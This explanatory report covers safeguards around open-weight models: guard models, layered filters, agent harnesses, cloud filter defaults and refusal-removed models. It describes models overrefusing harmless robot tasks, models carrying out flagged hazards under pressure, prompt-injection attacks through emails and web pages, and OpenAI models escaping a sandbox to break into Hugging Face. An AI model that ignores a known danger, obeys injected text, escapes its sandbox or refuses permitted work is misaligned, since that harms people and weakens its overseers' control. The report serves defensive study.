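A newer kind of guard model takes the deployer's policy as an input, so the deployer can change the policy by editing a document, without retraining the model. For example, a gaming forum could write rules about posts on cheating, which standard lists of harms are unlikely to cover. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and reasons about how the policy applies to a text before giving a conclusion. It is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

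A model that reads the policy may still apply it incorrectly. For *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger guard model labelled 46.3% of the texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose gpt-oss models they were built on scored about 32%, so the extra training helped, but OpenAI's internal tool scored 52.2%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

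The wording of the policy may matter too. Using a short policy written by hand, OpenAI measured an F1 of 79.9 for the smaller guard on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries. Manohararajah and Thangarasa gave the same model a different policy and measured 74.0 on the same benchmark. Other differences in the set-up could explain some of the gap, but a deployer should test a policy before relying on it, as with a system prompt.

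Long policies with exceptions are much harder. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty and asked each guard to list every rule the conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, such as a requirement for written consent that applies only when a user asks for location data. The hardest policies expressed such rules in invented terms that the guard had to learn from the policy. The table gives the share of cases in which each guard's list was exactly right.

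| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The test is stricter than most deployers need. The average conversation broke five to seven rules, and a service that blocks an answer for breaking even one rule does not need to identify them all. Still, 2% is too low for a deployer who wants to know which rule was broken or whether an exception applied.

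The second row suggests that splitting up the policy could help. When the researchers presented each rule separately, with its relevant exceptions and conditions, the same guard got 42.3% of the cases with exceptions exactly right. The guard could interpret most of the rules but performed poorly when it had to combine them into a whole policy. Checking rules separately takes more computation, because the policies with exceptions had about 29 rules each and every rule needed its own check. A deployer could reduce the computation by keeping the policy short and separately checking only the few rules that matter most.

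### Delay and running cost

A guard adds delay because it must check the request before the model starts, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Manohararajah and Thangarasa timed models of typical guard size on an NVIDIA B300, a data-centre chip. A model with 1.7 billion parameters took 27 milliseconds to write a short verdict, and one with four billion took 39 milliseconds, not counting the time to read the text. Few users would notice one such delay, but it recurs with each check when a guard checks an answer at several points as it appears.

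Reasoning guards use more computation because they write out an analysis before giving a verdict. OpenAI says the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a single H100, an expensive data-centre chip, and offers the smaller model for faster responses. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computation.

Large services save money by running a cheap check on every request and sending only suspicious ones to a stronger model. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm, using small classifiers designed to miss very little. DeepSeek's keyword list does the same job even more cheaply. Its system retracts an unsafe answer only if a keyword matches and V3 also flags it, so the system cannot catch a larger share of unsafe answers than either step would alone. Since the system caught about two-thirds of R1's unsafe answers to plain questions, the keyword list must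 have flagged at least that share. DeepSeek did not test the steps separately, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a better list or a better review model would help more.

People who run open weights themselves can also use a probe, a small classifier that adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. Anthropic estimates that its latest system, which begins with a probe, adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for its first classifiers. A company that buys access through someone else's interface cannot use a probe because it cannot see the activations. Someone also has to train a new probe for each model, whereas a guard that reads ordinary text works with any of them.

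Developers are also releasing small guards that read a policy. Mistral released one with three billion parameters in August 2026. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says it runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a small business could afford. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, says it gives one continuous score and writes no analysis. This keeps it fast, but the deployer has to choose the score at which to block an answer and gets no explanation to help correct a mistake.

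### When two layers miss the same thing

Deployers often justify adding a second filter with simple multiplication. If one layer misses 10% of unsafe items and another also misses 10%, they should together miss 1%. This is true only if the second layer is no more likely than usual to fail on the items the first one missed. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

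The last term equals B's ordinary miss rate if A and B make mistakes independently. If B always fails where A fails, the term is 1 and the second layer adds no protection.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested how often two reviewers miss the same actions in software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. The reviewers, both language models, each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions. They both missed 5.2%, nearly five times as many, so when one reviewer missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

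Pairing one of these reviewers with a different kind of check worked much better. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either reviewer did. Yet the patterns and one reviewer together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. For an equally accurate pair of layers, the number of independent layers they are worth is:

n = ln(share that both miss) ÷ ln(share that each misses)

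This gives about 1.3 for the two reviewers. When the miss rates differ, Yang uses their geometric mean, which gives about 2.1 for the patterns and the reviewer. The excess over 2 could be due to chance.

Some actions are hard for every reviewer, which explains part of the overlap, but Yang could not determine how much. Choosing reviewers from different companies helped little. Studies of other judging tasks had similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

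On a set of cloud-computing actions that the patterns were not written for, the patterns alone missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones, so these results do not show that a list of patterns is a good safeguard by itself. Adding cloud-computing patterns made the list more accurate but did not improve the combined system, because the language models already caught everything the new patterns caught. Yang's tests used ordinary labelled examples, with nobody trying to defeat the checks, so the low combined rate does not carry over to a determined attacker.

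DeepSeek's results show that a filter's miss rate on one set of answers can't be assumed to hold for another. The filter missed 34% of R1's unsafe answers to plain questions. Multiplying this by R1's 85.9% unsafe rate under jailbreaks gives an estimate of 29% unsafe final responses, but the measured rate was only 4.3%. Applying the filter's miss rate on jailbreaks to plain questions would instead underestimate the share of unsafe responses.

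V3 may also share some of R1's blind spots, since both come from the same base model and R1's training included data made for V3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. DeepSeek did not try a reviewer from another company, so the size of this effect in its service is unknown.

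False alarms accumulate with each added layer, because any one layer can block a request. If two filters each block 5% of safe requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block 9.75%. The figure is lower if their mistakes overlap, so a second filter similar to the first adds fewer false alarms but also less protection.

A deployer therefore has to test the model and its filters together. The children's tutor from the previous section uses a model that breaks its written policy on 5% to 8% of risky requests. A guard that misses a third of unsafe answers would reduce this to between 1.7% and 2.7% if it missed the same share of the tutor's bad answers. The real figure could be higher, because the tutor's bad answers may be the ambiguous ones, which a guard is also more likely to miss. The publisher can measure this by running the guard on the tutor's own bad answers and counting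 how many it stops. If the guard misses too many, a check that works differently, such as a list of topics that always go to a teacher, will probably help more than a second guard of the same kind.

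## Limits on what an agent can do

A model working as an agent uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or move a robot arm. A harmful action does damage as soon as the software carries it out, without anyone having to use the model's answer first. Training can make a model less likely to attempt such an action, but the harness, the software around the model, has to stop the attempts that still occur. Open-weight models seem to badly need limits in the harness, because some that rarely recommend a dangerous action in chat usually carry it out when they control a robot.

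### Permissions, isolation and approval

Permissions set which tools, files and accounts an agent may use. Isolation, or sandboxing, cuts the agent's commands off from the rest of the computer or from the internet, so a mistake cannot spread far. An approval step holds an action until a person or another model approves it.

Checking an agent's final answer is not enough to show that it acted safely. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can return a correct answer after opening records it had no permission to see. They tested ten harness configurations on 210 tasks and found that finishing a task was a poor indicator of having done it safely, and that violations built up as runs grew longer.

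Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines all three kinds of limit. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can change files only in its working folder, and it has to ask before going beyond those limits. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so the limits don't depend on the model following its instructions. Codex also keeps the project's version history read-only, which helps a user recover earlier work if the agent ruins the current files.

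Approval steps work badly when there are too many. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff dealt with the interruptions by letting the agent run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which allows almost anything a program can do. Users also approve commands they don't understand, or switch to a mode with no sandbox.

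OpenAI's remedy is a second model that reviews the requests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, and 99.3% of actions prompted by instructions that an attacker had planted.

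An automatic reviewer is a good replacement for a tired user clicking "yes", but it is a poor substitute for the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer checks only actions that need approval, so it can miss harm done inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

### The same hazards in chat and on a robot arm

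*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests whether models that are safe in chat stay safe when they act. It uses eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the scene makes it dangerous. In one, the operator asks the robot to put away a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. In another, following the day's instructions means pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas. The only safe response is to decline and tell someone.

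Each task came in six versions with the same information about the hazard. In the first, the model read a description and answered a chat question about what an imagined robot should do. In the last, it controlled a simulated robot arm, receiving camera images and issuing one command at a time. The versions in between introduced the changes gradually, for example by replacing the description with an image or asking for a plan written as robot commands. If a model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without adding information about the hazard.

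Alt ran three open-weight and three closed models ten times each on every version of every task. The study had 11,480 runs, including those on harmless versions and versions that offered a safe alternative. The table gives the share of hazardous runs in which a model chose or carried out the dangerous action, including after pressure from the operator.

| Model | Chat | Simulated robot arm |
|---|---|---|
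| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The overall rate rose in all eleven tasks, but the open-weight models account for the increase. Their combined rate rose by 65 percentage points (95% interval 49 to 78). The closed models' rate changed by −1 point (interval −13 to 8), so there was no measurable rise, but a small one is still possible.

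The closed models had other faults. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never followed the dangerous instruction at once when it controlled the robot, but it gave in to pressure in about a quarter of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless robot tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models.

### What could explain the gap

The models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe runs across all six versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing the bleach and acid would produce chlorine gas, poured anyway, and told the operator, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out."

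Alt suggests that safety training covers conversations much better than control loops, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. If so, refusals learned in chat may not carry over to answers given as robot commands. One of the largest increases for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 came when they first had to answer in commands, which fits this explanation. Another came when the simulator began carrying out the commands, which fits it less well.

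A strong tendency to finish the task may also contribute. Offering a safe way to do the job cut the unsafe rate from 40% to 25% when models worked one command at a time. In that mode, models that first declined later complied under pressure 22% of the time, compared with 10% in chat. Neither result proves a cause, since Alt could observe only what the models wrote and did.

The gap between the open and closed models may come from differences in how their developers trained them to work with tools, since publishing a model's weights does not itself make it less safe. Alt also counted answers blocked by a provider's safety filter as refusals, so the closed models' results may include some protection from outside the weights. The study tested only three models of each kind, which is too few to show how open-weight models behave in general.

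The rise within each open-weight model is better supported. An AI judge scored the chat answers, and in a blind check Alt agreed with all 33 of the judge's "safe" ratings on hazardous or safe-alternative tasks. Simulator scores came from the state of the simulated world, without a judge. The study's main weaknesses are that it covered eleven tasks on one simulated arm and set every model to low reasoning effort. Unsafe actions could be more common in real use, because the open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested they suspected a test.

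A harness could prevent some of these accidents but not all. In five of the eleven tasks, the hazard was identifiable from the laboratory's sample records, so software that checked each action against the records could stop the robot from mixing bleach and acid. The knife accident is harder to prevent because putting an object in a box is a normal action that the robot needs permission to do, and no deployer can list every object that is dangerous in every place. Permissions work for limits that someone can write down in advance. For other hazards, the deployer needs a model that applies its knowledge of hazards when it acts, or a reviewer that can see the scene.

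### One model in three harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models in three harnesses that anyone can download: OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes. Each of the 128 cases combined an ordinary task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to read, such as an email, a web page or a set-up guide. Each case ran three times in a fresh sandbox with simulated services. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

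| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Moving GLM-5.2 from the OpenClaw harness to Nanobot cut successful attacks by more than three-quarters, while its task completion rate fell only from 95.3% to 92.9%. The same move lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's completion rate more, from 94.5% to 80.0%. No harness was best for every model, so a deployer who chooses the model and the harness separately cannot expect to get the safest combination.

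Closed models were not clearly safer here. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 75.6% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 47.7% against Claude Opus 4.7, both well above the rate against MiniMax M3.

The harnesses differ in how they indicate where a text came from and what the user has authorised, which may explain much of the variation. In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away login credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the same request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues caution that such comparisons don't establish the cause. Alt's robot tests, by contrast, gave almost the same results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in two harnesses. The attacks in *HarnessRisk* rely on the model mistaking an attacker's text for a legitimate instruction, so how a harness labels its sources probably matters more in those attacks than in Alt's tests.

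Recognising an attack did not reliably stop it. MiniMax M3 identified the risk in 97.9% of its OpenClaw runs, yet 31.2% of the attacks succeeded. In all three harnesses, attacks on the harness's settings succeeded most often. Deployers should therefore keep those settings where the agent cannot change them.

Adding protection to an existing harness also helps. *SafeHarness* (2026) reports that a security layer reduced unsafe behaviour by 18.7 to 22.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and by 22.7 to 23.7 points for DeepSeek-Reasoner. DeepSeek-Reasoner had behaved unsafely in 57.3% of runs in one unprotected harness. In a set-up with several cooperating agents, the share of completed tasks fell from 86.5% to 77.9%, which the researchers attribute to blocked unsafe actions rather than lost ability.

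### OpenAI's measurement after an intrusion

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test deliberately omitted the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident describes a new evaluation of how likely a model is to compromise systems outside the scope of its task. Using the production harness and system prompt could reduce that likelihood to less than 1% of its level with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models.

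The result is preliminary. OpenAI gives a ratio without the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how often the protected models still misbehaved. The report is also inconsistent about what OpenAI tested, naming ChatGPT's harness in one place and Codex's in another. METR examined the same incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but did not set out to check the claims in OpenAI's report.

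Because OpenAI did not test the prompt and the harness separately, people who run open-weight models cannot tell which one they need. A deployer could write a similar prompt if the prompt produced most of the benefit, but would need the software if the harness did. The incident involved only closed models, so the size of the benefit for open-weight models is also unknown.

The incident also shows the risk of relying on isolation alone. OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable and that each security goal needs several independent ones. A sandbox protects well against an agent's ordinary mistakes, but less well against a capable agent that searches for a way out. OpenAI's reviewer model would be a useful second layer, since in preliminary tests on runs from the incident it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

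### Harnesses that anyone can download

A developer that publishes only weights keeps its harness, and any protection the harness gives, for its own service. OpenAI has published the code for Codex, but ChatGPT's harness runs on OpenAI's servers. The inconsistency in the incident report matters because deployers can copy much more of the protection if OpenAI measured Codex than if it measured ChatGPT.

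Codex also works with open-weight models. In *OpenAI Codex with Ollama*, Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models locally, describes an option to start Codex with the smaller gpt-oss model on the user's own computer. The sandbox does not depend on which model runs inside it. The reviewer is less portable because, although OpenAI publishes its code and written policy, the model Trębacz and colleagues tested in that role, GPT-5.4 Thinking, is closed. A deployer who wants everything to run locally would have to use an open-weight reviewer and measure its error rate separately.

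Other harnesses allow much more by default. *Permissions* documents the default rules for OpenCode, another coding agent. The table compares them with Codex's usual settings for a folder under version control.

| Action | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit files elsewhere on the computer | Asks first | Allowed |
| Run a command that uses the internet | Asks first | Allowed |

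OpenCode's main exception is that it asks for permission before reading certain settings files, which often contain passwords. Users can add stricter rules, and an organisation can impose bans that a project cannot override. But by default, the agent can edit files anywhere its user can. If it runs an open-weight model that tends to act before mentioning the danger, almost nothing will prevent a bad decision from being carried out.

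Users can also easily switch off safe defaults. In Codex, a single option removes both the sandbox and the approval steps. *HarnessSafe* (2026) notes that people who want agents to work quickly commonly approve routine actions in advance or choose a mode that requires no approval. Users are therefore more likely to keep a harness on if it confines the agent but rarely interrupts them than if it relies on constant approval requests.

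*HarnessRisk* did not include Codex, and OpenAI has not said how its harness affects open-weight models, so neither source shows how much Codex's default settings protect someone who runs gpt-oss at home. Developers could provide that evidence by testing each new model in a public harness with default settings before releasing the weights.

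## Which safeguards reach real deployments

A filter or harness protects users only if their deployer uses it. Some cloud platforms filter open-weight models by default, while others leave customers to add a filter. There is much less evidence about which safeguards are used in companies' finished products or by people who run models themselves. If much of a model's use is unfiltered, making the weights safer can prevent more unsafe answers than extending the filter to more users. Neither step does much to stop people who intend harm, because they can choose a deployment without safeguards.

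### What cloud platforms switch on

By default, Microsoft filters the models it sells directly through Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes looser rules for an older version of the service. Filtering is optional on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform (*Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*), and for Meta's Llama 4 models on Google Cloud (*Fully-managed Llama models*). Together AI, a smaller host, announced an optional filter in *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023).

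| Host | Filter on by default? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, current portal | Yes | Apply to Microsoft for permission to switch it off |
| Microsoft, older portal | Yes | Switch it off for any deployment |
| AWS | No | Create a filter and name it in the request |
| Google, managed Llama 4 | No | Run Llama Guard separately and send it the text |
| Together AI, in 2023 | No | Add one setting to the request |

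Microsoft's current rule probably keeps the filter on for most customers, because it is on by default and removing it requires filling in a form. In the older portal, customers can remove the filter with a single switch. They can also lose it by accident, because requests sent through any interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API are not filtered.

A default filter can still leave parts of a product uncovered. For two Llama models that accept images, Microsoft filters only the text. Microsoft can check the tool calls of agents built with its own agent service, but an agent's filter settings completely replace the underlying model's. A company that writes custom settings and forgets tool calls therefore leaves them unchecked. The settings are also easy to misread, because Microsoft labels the level that flags the most content "least restrictive" and the level that flags the least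 "most restrictive".

Google Cloud says its managed service for Llama 4, "unlike previous versions", does not use the Llama Guard safety filter. The sample requests in its *Request Llama predictions* contain no filter setting either. Customers can add Llama Guard themselves, but it accepts only 128,000 tokens per request, about a quarter of what one Llama 4 model can read and a tenth of what the other can. It also accepts only one image per request, while Llama 4 accepts three. Customers with long documents or several images would have to split them up before checking them.

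AWS customers have to set up their own filter, but AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* describes how an organisation can impose one filter on all its accounts, so that coverage does not depend on each team remembering to add it. The filter does not check a model's written reasoning, so a deployer using a model such as DeepSeek-R1 should hide the reasoning from users or check it separately.

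Some hosts use a lack of safeguards as a selling point. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Venice.ai, which offers 144 models, including mainstream ones and others advertised as uncensored. Venice paid the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of models with refusals removed, to alter a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The resulting model reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests, and others have since published 73 repackaged copies of it.

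A customer therefore learns little about the protection around a model from its name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists safety layers among the things that differ between hosts, though the study itself compares prices, speed and usage. The platforms' documentation describes what customers can set but not how many keep, weaken or add a filter, so it cannot show what share of hosted use a filter covers.

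### What companies put into products

Evidence about companies that build products is indirect. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, reports that developers often struggle to find a filter with the behaviour, speed and accuracy they need. A company that wants a filter could therefore still launch without one.

Many companies also start from weights that someone has changed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face and found that 21% went to models made by supervised fine-tuning and 16% to models made by further pretraining. Another 7% went to models changed at least twice. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that standard tests often miss this. The download figures show how many people are exposed to the risk, but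 they do not separate changes that weakened safeguards from changes that left them alone.

Applications that use or recommend models with their refusals removed are better documented. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Because 10a Labs searched for that feature, the sample doesn't represent ordinary products, but it does show how developers choose a model. Dolphin models power 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama lists Dolphin in its catalogue and installs it with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face.

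New applications of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, several months before a new tool greatly increased the supply of altered models. This timing is only a correlation, but it also suggests that developers use whatever is easiest to install. If so, a guard model that came with the same one-line command would probably reach many more products than one that companies have to find and connect themselves.

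### Servers that people run themselves

The largest body of data on self-run models comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days of scanning, the researchers found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries.

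At least 201 of these servers, about 0.1%, used a standard system prompt that told the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could read only some of the prompts. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication covering the study, reports that system prompts were visible for roughly a quarter of the models, and that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

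Most of the visible prompts did not ask for anything harmful, which fits the view that deployers leave safeguards out more often than they remove them. However, a harmless prompt may also contain no safety instructions, and the study did not count the servers that ran a filter. The share of self-hosted use that a filter covers is unknown.

More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, and many of those that stayed online required no login. If a server had both tool calling and no login, a stranger might be able to make the model use tools as well as generate text. Quantization, which can impair safety training, is also widespread. Of the formats SentinelLABS saw, 72% stored each weight in about four bits.

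The survey is also biased because it misses anyone who kept Ollama's default setting, as a careful home user would. About a third of the servers it found were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, and another third were on home and telecom networks. The number of servers is also a poor measure of use, since 36% of them appeared only once and 13% produced nearly 76% of all observations.

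### Versions with their refusals removed

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published at least 3,471 original models with their refusals deliberately removed, according to 10a Labs. Others turned these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of them suited to home computers. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, made it possible to remove refusals with a single command. Monthly releases of altered models rose from about 89 before Heretic to about 338 after it.

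These models are hard to withdraw because people have copied them. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, but other people's copies of its 936 versions remain available. Action against the large accounts would still affect more of the supply than action against the original producers, 61% of whom published only one model.

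10a Labs used an AI model to sort the repositories and no person checked the results, so the totals are approximate. More importantly, 10a Labs counted repositories, not downloads. Thousands of rarely used models would matter less than one popular one, so these counts don't measure what share of all use runs on altered weights.

### How coverage changes the unsafe rate

Even without knowing the real coverage, we can calculate how much it matters. If s is the share of use behind a filter, then:

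overall unsafe rate = s × (rate with filter) + (1 − s) × (rate without filter)

The two unsafe rates come from DeepSeek's tests of R1. On plain questions, 8.5% of answers were unsafe with the company's filter and 25.2% without it. Under jailbreaks, the rates were 4.3% with the filter and 85.9% without it. The last row of the table shows the result if better training halved the unsafe rate of the weights and the filter still let through the same fraction of unsafe answers.

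| Share of use behind the filter | Plain questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 16.9% | 45.1% |
| 0.1 | 23.5% | 77.7% |
| 0.5, with safer weights | 8.4% | 22.6% |

On plain questions, making the weights safer lowers the unsafe rate more than extending the filter to more use. When the filter covers half of use, the unsafe rate is 16.9%. Raising coverage to 90% cuts it to 10.2%, while halving the unsafe rate of the weights themselves cuts it to 8.4%. Even filtering every copy would only cut it to 8.5%, because the filter misses about a third of the unsafe answers to plain questions. Safer weights help everyone who runs the model, with or without the filter.

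This result depends on the filter passing the same fraction of unsafe answers. Better training might instead remove only the obvious ones, which the filter was already catching. In the worst case, the rate with the filter would stay at 8.5%, and the overall rate at half coverage would be 10.6%, slightly worse than the rate from raising coverage to 0.9. A developer should therefore measure the new weights' rate of unsafe answers both with and without a filter.

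Under jailbreaks the order reverses, and raising filter coverage helps more than making the weights safer. Raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the unsafe rate from 45.1% to 12.5%, while safer weights cut it to 22.6%, because this filter blocks nearly all the unsafe answers that the jailbreaks get from R1. At 0.9 coverage, the 10% of use without a filter produces about 69% of all unsafe answers, compared with about a quarter on plain questions.

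### People who intend harm choose their deployment

The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to use a product with a filter. That is false for people who want unsafe answers, but it may be roughly true for people who get them by accident, since they seldom know what protects the product they are using.

Suppose that 1,000 people use a model, 900 of them behind a filter, and that ten of them each try one jailbreak. R1's rates imply that about one of the ten would succeed if they were spread at random, and that eight or nine would if they all picked a deployment without a filter. Coverage is 90% in both cases, but in the second, s is zero for the people attempting jailbreaks.

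People who misuse models do make this kind of selection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found, 25% were openly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud and writing malware. One person built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on an existing Dolphin model by adding prompts and tools, without changing the model further.

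People who misuse a model may not need their own hardware. SentinelLABS points out that an attacker can send work to someone else's open server for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. If the server is on a home connection, the traffic also appears to come from an ordinary household.

But s is not exactly zero for misusers as a group. SentinelLABS also notes that leading AI companies have reported criminals and state-backed attackers using the companies' own monitored services. Some of these users want the strongest model available, and others may not know how to run a model themselves. A host's default filter can stop them, and account monitoring can catch them over time.

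*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about controls on running models in general. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how models are run, and finds that commercial technology for fifteen of them was already in operation. They are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium ability. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

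### What the formula leaves out

A single unsafe rate counts a prejudiced remark the same as instructions for a weapon. Developers should apply the formula separately to each kind of harm, because filters also catch some kinds better than others. DeepSeek's filter caught a larger share of R1's unsafe answers about illegal activity than of those involving discrimination, so using it more widely would reduce the answers about illegal activity more.

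The formula also leaves out false refusals. DeepSeek's filter lowered the rate of safe answers to plain questions by five percentage points, so at a coverage of 0.9 the average drop across users would be 4.5 points. Safer weights may cause a similar drop, and it would affect everyone who runs them, including deployers who already have a good filter.

Tampering lowers the value of both options. 10a Labs cites a study by Sokhansanj (2025) in which models with their refusals removed complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Suppose 5% of all use runs on such models and never has a filter. Halving the unsafe rate in the original weights at half coverage then gives an overall unsafe rate of 11.5% instead of 8.4%, and raising coverage to 0.9 gives 12.6% instead of 10.2%. These figures mix two different tests and the 5% is invented, so they only illustrate the effect.

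Safer weights still do slightly better in this example, but the altered versions account for 5% of use and about a third of the remaining unsafe answers. More refusal training would not reduce that third, because people make those versions to remove refusals. Most altered versions would still lack knowledge that a developer had filtered out of the training data.

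## What release guidance expects of developers and deployers

A developer rarely knows who will run its weights, so it has to write its release documents based on assumptions about what protections deployers will add. Governments, nonprofits and other companies have published advice on releasing weights based on similar assumptions. Most of the recent advice agrees that developers should test a version of the model with its refusals removed, and that other people have to supply much of the protection outside the weights. Sources disagree on how to judge the test results, how much data filtering achieves, and whether accidents deserve as much attention as attacks.

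### What developers leave to deployers

For its closed models, OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model together with the protections around it. It called the gpt-oss document a model card because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. A deployer who adds no safeguards gets a model trained to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default. OpenAI warns that businesses may need extra safeguards "in some contexts", but each business has to work out whether its own context is one of them.

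OpenAI supplies some of the parts that a deployer can assemble. It published a guide to the chat format that gpt-oss needs, and simple harnesses for browsing the web and running Python code. Other large developers also offer such parts.

| Developer | What it offers deployers besides the weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that applies the deployer's policy, and basic harnesses |
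| Meta | Llama Guard, and a suggested Llama 4 system prompt meant to reduce needless refusals |
| Google | ShieldGemma |
| Mistral | Shieldstral, and advice to use a moderation service instead of the old safety prompt |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard |
| DeepSeek | The review prompt from its own filter, without the keyword list |
| Moonshot AI | Tools for running agents at scale |

These guards do nothing until a deployer connects them. Advice on system prompts has also moved away from asking for more caution. Meta and Mistral both dropped their early safety prompts, and Moonshot removed the default prompt from Kimi K2.5. A deployer who follows current advice therefore depends more on the training in the weights, and on a filter if there is one, than a Llama 2 deployer did in 2023.

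Developers also differ in which version of a model they test. DeepSeek reported results for R1 both with and without its filter, so a downloader can find the relevant figure. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 for estimating possible harm from how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. Refusal rates are useful to a deployer who does not modify the weights, but they are a poor guide to what someone could do with the model after removing the refusals.

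### Testing a model with its refusals removed

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Its researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, and then to do as well as possible on tests related to biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

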